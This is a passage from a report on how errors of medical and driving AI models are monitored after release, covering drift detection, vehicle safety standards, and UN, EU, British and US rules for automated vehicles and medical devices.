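The drift test was also much more sensitive to some changes than to others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but did not detect an increase in patients aged 65 or over until it reached 30%. With 4,000 images it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases tested. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

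Drift probably did little harm in a model that Clalit Health Services used to choose patients for follow-up by nurses. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new kit for measuring a blood enzyme, one of the model's 48 inputs, and its monitoring had detected the change by the middle of the year, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025). The paper notes that the same drift in a more important input could have affected the final risk score.

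A model's predictions can also become less accurate without a change in AUROC, a common measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes models for predicting acute kidney injury that ranked patients about equally well over nine years, while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, this drift can lead them to treat too many or too few patients.

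Newer work is more encouraging about monitoring without labels. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a 2025 study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, detected shifts due to changes in patients, admission sources and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift improved its performance during the pandemic. This shows that acting on drift alarms can help, but not that every alarm means the model has become worse. Kore and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which hospitals use drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels.

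### Monitoring in practice

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has published one of the few detailed accounts of routine monitoring. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms that Mayo developed and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Staff receive automatic alerts about technical failures every day. Each week they check usage, failures and drift with control charts and statistical tests, and each year they review every algorithm with its users.

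Some of the most useful alarms came from counting how often each algorithm ran. Two of the counts fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the technical infrastructure had cut off the images, and Mayo retired the algorithm because Mayo already had an alternative. A monitor that checks only an algorithm's outputs would have had nothing to check in either case.

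Mayo still depends on people to find wrong outputs. For three algorithms that outline organs or other structures, specialists correct the outlines and Mayo stores the corrected versions, so their ordinary work also produces labels. The account does not show what share of errors the staff catch. Most of the algorithms process images or outline anatomy rather than diagnose disease.

Hospitals that buy software usually know less about how it works than Mayo knows about its own. Vendors could help by supplying monitors with their products. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that signals low confidence in radiology software while it is in use, and suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025)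 cites a study that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Without such a plan, a hospital can still count the scans the software reads and flags, but it has to collect the diagnoses itself to learn how many patients the software misses.

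## What vehicle standards and regulators require

Engineers who build automated vehicles can follow five standards that deal with errors. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Neither the standards nor the new United Nations rules set a minimum share of model errors that a runtime monitor must catch. The UN rules rely heavily on the safety case, which is the vehicle industry's usual name for an assurance case.

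### A pedestrian missed in glare

Suppose a driverless car is heading into low sun and its camera network misses a pedestrian crossing the road. If the chip that adjusts the camera's exposure has failed, the problem falls under ISO 26262, the standard on functional safety. If the camera works as designed but the sun is too bright for it, the problem is a functional insufficiency, which falls under ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). The remaining standards cover the network's training, the whole vehicle and the safety case.

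| Standard | What engineers would look for | What the maker decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A failed exposure chip or a frozen image | How to detect each fault |
| ISO 21448 | Low sun as a cause of missed pedestrians | How rare the remaining misses must be |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Too few backlit pedestrians in the training data | How many are enough |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Whether the whole car stays safe, for example by slowing down | The risk target and the fallback |
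| UL 4600 | Signs in field data that a claim about glare is false | What to measure, and the threshold |

Engineers who followed only ISO 26262 would probably not find the problem if the camera itself was working.

### Faults, integrity levels and time limits

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the injuries from a hazard could be, how often the car is in a situation where they could happen, and whether the people involved could prevent them. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Failing to brake for a pedestrian in city traffic would be rated D for a driverless car, because the injury may be fatal, pedestrians are common and nobody on board can brake.

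A supervising driver can lower the level. In this example, it falls to C if at least 90% of drivers would avoid the harm, and to B if at least 99% would. A maker that overestimates how closely its drivers watch the road will therefore design weaker safeguards.

For hardware, the standard uses diagnostic coverage, which is the share of a part's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. At level D, no more than 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware may come from faults that can lead directly to the hazard. The usual target for all random hardware failures that could cause one such hazard is less than one per 100 million hours. Suppose the exposure chip fails once in a million hours and a check detects 99% of its failures. Undetected failures of that chip alone would occur once in 100 million hours, using up the entire allowance.

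Detection also has to be quick. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. If this interval is 500 milliseconds for a frozen image, a check that takes 200 milliseconds and a response that takes 250 would leave 50 milliseconds to spare.

### Why diagnostic coverage does not carry over to model errors

Like diagnostic coverage for hardware, coverage in the residual-rate formula is what a mechanism catches divided by everything it should catch. But the evidence for a hardware figure depends on conditions that model errors do not meet.

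Engineers can list the ways a chip fails, such as an output stuck at one value, and look up roughly how often each occurs. They can then inject each fault and count how many the check detects. Nobody has such a list for a neural network, because its errors depend on what is in front of the camera. Its error rate also depends on where the vehicle drives, so the same network may miss few pedestrians in a cloudy city and many in one with long, sunny evenings.

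Duplication detects hardware faults because two identical chips seldom fail independently at the same moment. But two copies of the same network will miss the same pedestrian in the same image, so comparing their outputs could catch nearly every fault in the computer that runs them without catching any errors in what the network learned.

A hardware fault has a start time, so engineers can measure the interval from that point. For a missed pedestrian, the deadline also depends on the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian.

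ISO 26262 does not assign software a failure rate or diagnostic coverage of this kind. It treats software errors as systematic faults, which developers should prevent through careful design and testing. A safety assessor therefore cannot use a camera unit's 99% figure to judge the network. Suppose the camera develops a fault once in 100,000 hours and a monitor catches 99% of these faults, while the network dangerously misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 60% of these misses. Undetected misses would then be 4,000 times as common as undetected camera faults.

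### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the manufacturer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that set off the wrong behaviour, such as low sun. They can then fit a lens hood, add radar, reduce the car's speed or exclude low sun from the operational design domain. They can also add a runtime monitor, such as Tesla's visibility monitor, but the standard does not require one.

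Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because engineers have to find them first. Engineers may have tested low sun and wet roads separately without discovering that sunlight reflected from a wet road hides a person in pale clothes. They have to search for such combinations and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criterion and a validation target, such as a distance to drive without the hazard. If the hazard has to be very rare, the distance required by the rule of three becomes impractical to drive.

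ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both standards to AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) derives safety requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's requirements, and then derives data requirements from those. For the missed pedestrian, engineers might specify images of people in light and dark clothes, with the sun behind them at several heights. The standard covers the dataset from design to maintenance and requires monitoring after release. It gives engineers a good way to find a gap in the data, such as a lack of images with glare, but only after somebody has thought to require them.

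### From the whole vehicle to the safety case

ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, testing and operation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) is the British edition. The section on AI in the late draft (ISO, 2024) is an informative annex, so it gives advice but sets no requirements. The draft also exempts systems that were already in operation or development when the standard was published.

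A manufacturer could follow a standard such as ISO/TS 5083 without measuring how well its monitor works. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) proposes a safety case in which the evidence for operational monitoring includes documented techniques that have passed an audit against that standard. Such an audit can confirm that the manufacturer has a procedure for glare, but a test is needed to show whether the monitor recognises glare soon enough.

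UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, makes the safety case the main requirement. Koopman, whose criticism of Waymo appears above, was its principal author. The standard lists topics the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't include a pass/fail road test. It also requires safety performance indicators of the kind described earlier, with thresholds.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its camera network misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians within 30 metres in low sun. Engineers can check this by searching the car's recordings for pedestrians whom lidar tracked but the camera network missed. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, four or more misses among 10,000 pedestrians would occur about 2% of the time, so finding four is a good reason to reject the claim, even if the car hit nobody. This count excludes pedestrians whom lidar also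 missed.

Choosing a useful indicator is difficult. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a UN working group with results from testing indicators on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In those results, available on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. If the scores for crashes and normal driving followed bell curves of the same width, the distance indicator would catch only about 26% of crashes at a false alarm rate of 1%. It might still reveal a worsening trend across a fleet. Schubert and colleagues found no published process for choosing indicators, so outsiders can seldom check how companies choose theirs.

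### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for all members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, and each member decides how much of it to adopt into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that require an authority to approve each vehicle type before sale and that recognise each other's approvals.

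Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts require a maker to have an audited safety management system, a safety case and a process for monitoring its vehicles and reporting incidents. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, quotes a rule that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. The draft sets no numerical threshold for this, such as a required coverage or false alarm rate, but authorities may demand demonstrations or extra tests.

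The maker mainly has to describe how the system responds to failures. An amendment proposed in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for a description of this response, such as a fallback, redundancy or switching off some functions. A proposal for the official guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, clarifies that "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" cover any failure in the system's capability to drive within its operational design domain. This seems to include missing a pedestrian in glare. But the examples that follow are all warning signals or faults, so a maker could argue that a network making an ordinary error has not failed.

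Reporting rules may reveal more such errors, though makers can report only the errors they find. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also contains a proposal that makers report repeated deviations from the driving requirements and cases where remote support does not work as the safety case describes. The remote agent's wrong answer in Austin might belong in such a report.

Governments are already discussing changes. Britain has pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. It also wants the group to consider how a system should perform when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to some of Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. Japan has proposed examining end-to-end systems, which rely on a single model. Such a model may not produce a list of objects, so a monitor that checks objects' labels and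 positions would not work.

The new rules do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, leaves the driver responsible for controlling the vehicle at all times.

### European and British law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Its original text suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible acceptance criterion. This is the same rate as the hypothetical target used earlier for hazardous errors, but a limit on deaths is less demanding because most hazardous errors kill nobody. Authorities also test the complete vehicle. The manufacturer must explain how the system handles failures, but the regulation sets no minimum coverage for a runtime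 monitor.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim either for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, or for safer roads overall. A company takes legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and the government must monitor these vehicles' general performance and report on it every year.

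The Act does not require anyone to measure a runtime monitor's performance, although regulations made under it could. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Federal and Californian rules

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which do not explicitly address driverless systems, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). States decide whether and how driverless vehicles may operate. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) notes that self-certification relies mainly on reports made after sale, while type approval relies mainly on tests and documents completed beforehand. No federal standard requires a carmaker to measure or describe a monitor for model errors.

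The most important reports come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system or a Level 2 feature was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to collect these reports for another three years, with simpler requirements.

The order would not produce a report if the network missed a pedestrian but the car did not hit them. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, wants reports to state whether the car had left its operational design domain, asked for help or begun a minimal risk manoeuvre. It also wants the number of miles driven with the system on, which is needed to calculate crash rates.

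Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2026. The bill would require makers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Under an earlier draft, makers could certify their own cases, Smart Cities Dive reported. A maker could therefore describe its monitor in a document that no outside assessor had approved. Brooks (2026) objected in testimony to a House committee that the draft would allow commercial use without even a minimal federal safety evaluation and would limit reporting to crashes.

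NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. The comment period runs until July 2027. The guidance could encourage manufacturers to measure how well their monitors work, but not require it.

California requires more detail about failures. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, which dates from a December 2025 revision of the state's regulations, has fields for the time, place and causes of each system failure. A maker might report a failure in glare under both "software issue" and "weather conditions". The form has no field for how many failures the monitor missed or how early it raised an alarm. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send a maker a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Some of these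 notices may involve errors that the maker's own monitoring missed.

### Prescriptive tests or a safety case

Older vehicle rules often contain tests that a car either passes or fails. The UN's 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping, for example, requires a car to avoid a collision with a visible vehicle that cuts in front of it if the time to collision exceeds

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. For a vehicle travelling 30 km/h more slowly, the limit is about 1.04 seconds. Anyone with a test track can repeat this test, and every maker has to meet the same limit. This is the best reason for prescriptive tests, because a regulator can enforce the limit without having to judge the maker's reasoning.

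Consumer Reports similarly argues that the UN's benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" is insufficient without objective criteria. In its 2024 survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. Federal law already requires US safety standards to be specific and objective, so a standard based on a safety case would be a major change.

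The best reason for a safety case is that nobody can write a test for every situation. No cut-in test would have shown that Waymo's cars could treat waiting for a school bus as being blocked by an obstruction. Makers can also train a system for a published test, and by the rule of three, even an honest pass in a few dozen runs shows little about rare errors. A safety case can include prediction software, remote staff and map updates, and the maker has to revise it when field data contradict a claim.

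Defenders of the UN approach value this flexibility. The University of Warwick's *Global rules for automated vehicles announced* describes the safety case and continuous learning from deployments as a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. China is combining the approaches. It helped draft the global regulation but is adding more detailed technical requirements in its national standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China's mandatory standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

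A safety case depends on a competent assessor who is free to reject it. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The draft US bill was open to this criticism because it adopted the safety case but let the manufacturer certify it.

Software updates make the assessor's work harder. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that UN rules regulate AI through manufacturers' management processes, partly to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update. Frequent approvals would delay useful repairs, but an audit of processes can miss a new error. Waymo's August 2025 update introduced the school bus problem, which a short pre-release test with a stationary bus might have revealed.

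Regulators could require some measurements without prescribing the whole design. They could specify conditions such as low sun, fog and closed lanes, and have makers report the share of hazardous errors that the monitor flags in time and the number of false alarms per hour. Makers would then have to show in the safety case that those figures are good enough for the roads and speeds in question. NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of this information, but only after crashes.

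## What medical device rules require

Before selling a medical device, a manufacturer has to work out how it could hurt patients, reduce those risks and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Most do this by following international standards, and regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain add their own rules. As with vehicles, none of these standards or rules sets a general minimum share of model errors that must be detected. They do determine when a manufacturer may count detection as reducing risk, and who has to look for errors after the sale.

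### A missed stroke under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, follows a chain from the source of a harm to the risk that remains after controls. For the stroke software that gives a patient with a blocked artery a score of 0.41, the chain could look like this:

| Step | Meaning | Stroke software |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Wrong information: the score triggers no alert |
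| Hazardous situation | Somebody is exposed to the hazard | The patient waits in the ordinary queue and nobody knows it is urgent |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health | Disability or death from late treatment |
| Risk control | A measure that reduces the risk | A monitor flags the score and a radiologist reads the scan promptly |
| Residual risk | What remains after the control | Strokes that are still missed |

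The "hazardous situation" is the closest match to a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, which vehicle engineers call a hazard.

Manufacturers often split the probability of harm into the chance that the hazardous situation occurs and the chance that it then leads to harm. In the earlier example, a monitor and prompt readings cut missed strokes from 20 a year to 5.6. If 30% (an invented figure) of the patients whose strokes are missed suffer lasting harm because of the delay, the number harmed falls from 6 a year to about 1.7.

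ISO 14971 has no separate factor for detection, so a monitor that detects model errors counts as a risk control only by lowering the probability of harm. Some engineers also use an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, which rates each failure for severity, frequency and ease of detection and multiplies the ratings. A manufacturer that lowers its estimate of the probability of harm because of the monitor and also gives the failure a good detection rating has counted the monitor twice.

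The standard ranks risk controls, and a manufacturer should first make the design safer, for example by training a better network. The second option is to add protective measures to the device, such as a runtime monitor. The last is to give users information, such as a warning that a low score does not rule out a stroke. If the only safeguard is that a radiologist will eventually read every scan, the manufacturer is relying mostly on the weakest kind of control.

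A manufacturer must also verify that each control works and check whether it creates new risks. This control depends on both the monitor flagging bad scores and a prompt, correct reading after each flag, so testing the monitor alone is not enough. The monitor's roughly 500 false alarms a year are a new risk because each extra reading delays another patient's scan.

BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American guide, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the same process and lists additional hazards that a manufacturer might otherwise overlook, including biased or badly managed data, systems that keep learning after release, and automation bias, which makes clinicians less likely to catch errors.

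### The software life cycle

IEC 62304 covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. It sorts software into three classes by the harm it could contribute to, on the assumption that the software will fail. Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury, and requires the most thorough design documents and tests. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk.

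Controls outside the software can lower its class, so assuming that people will catch errors can reduce the care that goes into the software. For example, a manufacturer could argue that the stroke software belongs in class A because radiologists read every scan anyway, so a missed alert leaves no unacceptable risk. This argument is weak for strokes because the ordinary reading may come too late. A supervising driver can similarly lower a car's integrity level.

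IEC 62304 was written for code that people can read. A detailed design of a neural network describes its layers but doesn't explain why the network misses strokes in small arteries. The standard is more useful after release, because it requires the manufacturer to record problem reports, investigate them and look for trends.

### Clearance by comparison

In the United States, the FDA clears more than 96% of AI-enabled devices through a route called 510(k), according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The older device does not have to contain any AI.

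In 2018, the FDA created a device type for software that prioritises urgent scans when it authorised ContaCT, a Viz.ai product for detecting blocked arteries in the brain. Makers of later stroke tools can compare their products with one of that type. The comparison shows whether a new tool detects about as many strokes as an old one, but not how many of the missed strokes anyone catches in time.

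FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes what manufacturers should submit. It asks for a risk file that follows ISO 14971 and recommends the American version of the AI guide. Test data should be independent of the training data, for example from different hospitals, and the manufacturer should report results by sex, age, scanner and other groups. However, a group need not be large enough to give a statistically reliable result unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. A device could therefore reach the market with an estimate for children that is too imprecise to distinguish good performance from dangerous performance.

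In the draft, FDA accepts that testing before release may not fully control the risks, because patients, diseases and input data change. It describes a plan for monitoring performance and factors that may affect it, such as missing values or changes in how clinicians use the device, and for telling users the results. FDA also notes that users are less likely to notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated.

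The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless the rules for that device type do. It can require monitoring for all devices of a new type, and it can make monitoring a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices. For most AI devices, submitting a plan is the manufacturer's choice.

Nearly two years later, the guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will not be legally binding. It had received 48 comments by April 2025, and FDA then put it on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now among FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

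### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer that finds an error has to repair it, and a significant change to a device can require a new submission to FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer make the changes it covers without a new submission. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong, and FDA authorises it together with the device.

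FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 (*FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

For the stroke software, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 180 of 200 strokes in a fixed test set. This lets the manufacturer respond quickly to drift, but the plan works only if the test reliably rejects weak versions. A version with a true detection rate of only 87% would find 180 or more strokes about 12% of the time. If the manufacturer retrained five times and released the first version to pass, the chance of releasing such a version could approach one half. A good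 plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test cases for each one.

### The dispute over who monitors

In autumn 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. In its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), FDA observed that developers mostly evaluate devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measures people use, where their data come from and what triggers closer evaluation, but it proposed no new policy.

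MedTech Dive reported more than 100 comments. The commenters disagreed mainly about who should do the work. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that existing quality rules already provide robust surveillance and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed the relevant duties in ISO 13485, the quality standard that US rules incorporate, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. These duties include gathering feedback, handling complaints and controlling products that do not meet their requirements.

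The industry is right that these duties apply to AI devices, but a complaint system only finds errors that somebody has noticed. A clinician who never learns that the software missed a stroke won't file a complaint. FDA also checks quality systems in inspections, and generally not when it reviews a 510(k) submission. RAPS lists risk management and complaint handling among the most frequent problems inspectors have found under the new quality rules.

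The manufacturers' association also suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after release. This is its least convincing argument, because scanners, laboratory tests and patients still change, and the drift described earlier mostly affected locked models.

Hospitals want monitoring but say it is the vendor's job. The American Hospital Association argues that hospitals cannot easily find flaws in models whose workings they cannot see, and that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to try. It wants standards that set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to inform users. It also wants the FDA to add AI-specific fields to its adverse-event reports. The American College of Surgeons also said vendors should do the monitoring.

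Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, wrote that people experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care. Ordinary performance measures seldom include these burdens.

The manufacturer and the hospital have to do this work together, because the manufacturer knows the model and can combine data from many sites, but the hospital has the diagnoses. In the earlier example, one hospital needed almost five months to collect the 78 confirmed strokes for an audit. A manufacturer with 50 such hospitals could collect that many in under three days if all of them sent their diagnoses promptly. But if the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% at one hospital, the combined figure would fall only to 89.8%. To detect a drop like that, the manufacturer would have to analyse each hospital separately, and each would still need almost five months to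 collect enough strokes.

A sensible division would have the manufacturer run the monitoring and act on the results, and the hospital supply outcomes and report changes such as a new scanner. Contracts can arrange this now, but small hospitals have little power to demand it, so FDA has good reason to require this division for high-risk devices.

### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, has revived the same dispute. A generative AI device might draft a radiology report or ask a patient about symptoms. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI by September 2026, but none that used generative AI.

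On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It explains that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to be tested in the usual way, on a representative sample, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. Its developers would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example by running it alongside real care without letting it affect patients.

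*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares two scales for rating risk with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The first scale measures how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting alone, and the second measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Greater independence corresponds to a higher probability of harm because it leaves fewer chances for a person to catch an error. This correspondence is only approximate, since software that only gives information can also mislead a reader who trusts it.

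In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales as a guide to evidence but opposes using them as a new device classification. It warns that if the boundaries are sharp, a small difference in wording could bring much heavier duties, so companies would design around the boundaries. It also notes that software can err by sending too many patients to hospital as well as too few.

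FDA's most important question is whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeated benchmarking, clinicians' reviews of samples and checks for drift among the possible monitoring methods. Lenz notes that FDA has offered to do this for other devices but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

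The trade makes sense only if the monitoring would find a dangerous error soon enough. Suppose a device drafts 10,000 reports a month, one in 500 contains a dangerous error, and clinicians review a random 100. On average, they would come across the first dangerous error after about five months, when the device would already have produced about 100. Random review of this size could be enough for a device whose drafts a radiologist always checks carefully, but not for one that acts alone.

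Many such devices will depend on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may update. FDA would hold the device manufacturer responsible for the finished product and asks how manufacturers should detect changes in the underlying model. Model developers could also give FDA confidential information about their models for manufacturers to cite.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that hospital and doctor groups again want developers held responsible, on the grounds that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Draft guidance on generative AI is a top priority for fiscal 2027, but Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

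### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to plan and run post-market surveillance, which includes actively collecting data on its device. The plan must contain indicators and thresholds for reassessing whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write regular safety reports, at least once a year for the higher-risk classes. These rules are stricter than those in the US, where most manufacturers can choose whether to submit a monitoring plan, although European manufacturers still choose their own thresholds.

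Manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if a patient has died. A manufacturer might argue that a single missed stroke is not a malfunction, because the instructions already state that the software detects only 90% of strokes. The regulation partly closes this gap with trend reporting, which requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. But a manufacturer can detect a rise in missed strokes only if it counts them.

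The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical AI that needs an outside assessment before sale. Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, build in automatic logging, and design it so that people can understand, override or stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require a test of how many errors the supervising clinicians catch.

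The EU AI Act requires hospitals to keep an AI device's logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a missed stroke but may be too short for a missed cancer, which can take longer to discover. The Act's duties for AI embedded in products are now reported to start in August 2028, a year later than originally set. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

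Britain strengthened its surveillance rules in June 2025, with a similar 15-day limit for reporting most serious incidents. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has also run the AI Airlock since 2024, a programme in which companies, regulators and health-service staff use real products to work through problems that existing rules do not handle well. One pilot project examined a service for monitoring AI tools across hospitals, and a second group of products followed in 2025. Taking part does not mean a product is approved. The programme's main value is that the MHRA can learn what monitoring in a hospital involves before writing rules about it.

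### How devices and vehicles differ

The danger from a model error in a car depends mostly on speed, distance and who is in the way, and the system has seconds to react. With diagnostic software, the danger depends on how ill the patient is and whether anyone looks at the scan again, which may take minutes for a stroke and months for a cancer. Bystanders often see a car's error as it happens, but a missed diagnosis looks like a normal result until another test contradicts it. In the United States, companies in both fields must report certain events to their regulators, and hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Neither reporting system would normally record a pedestrian whom a car failed to detect but did not hit, or a stroke that nobody traced back to the software.
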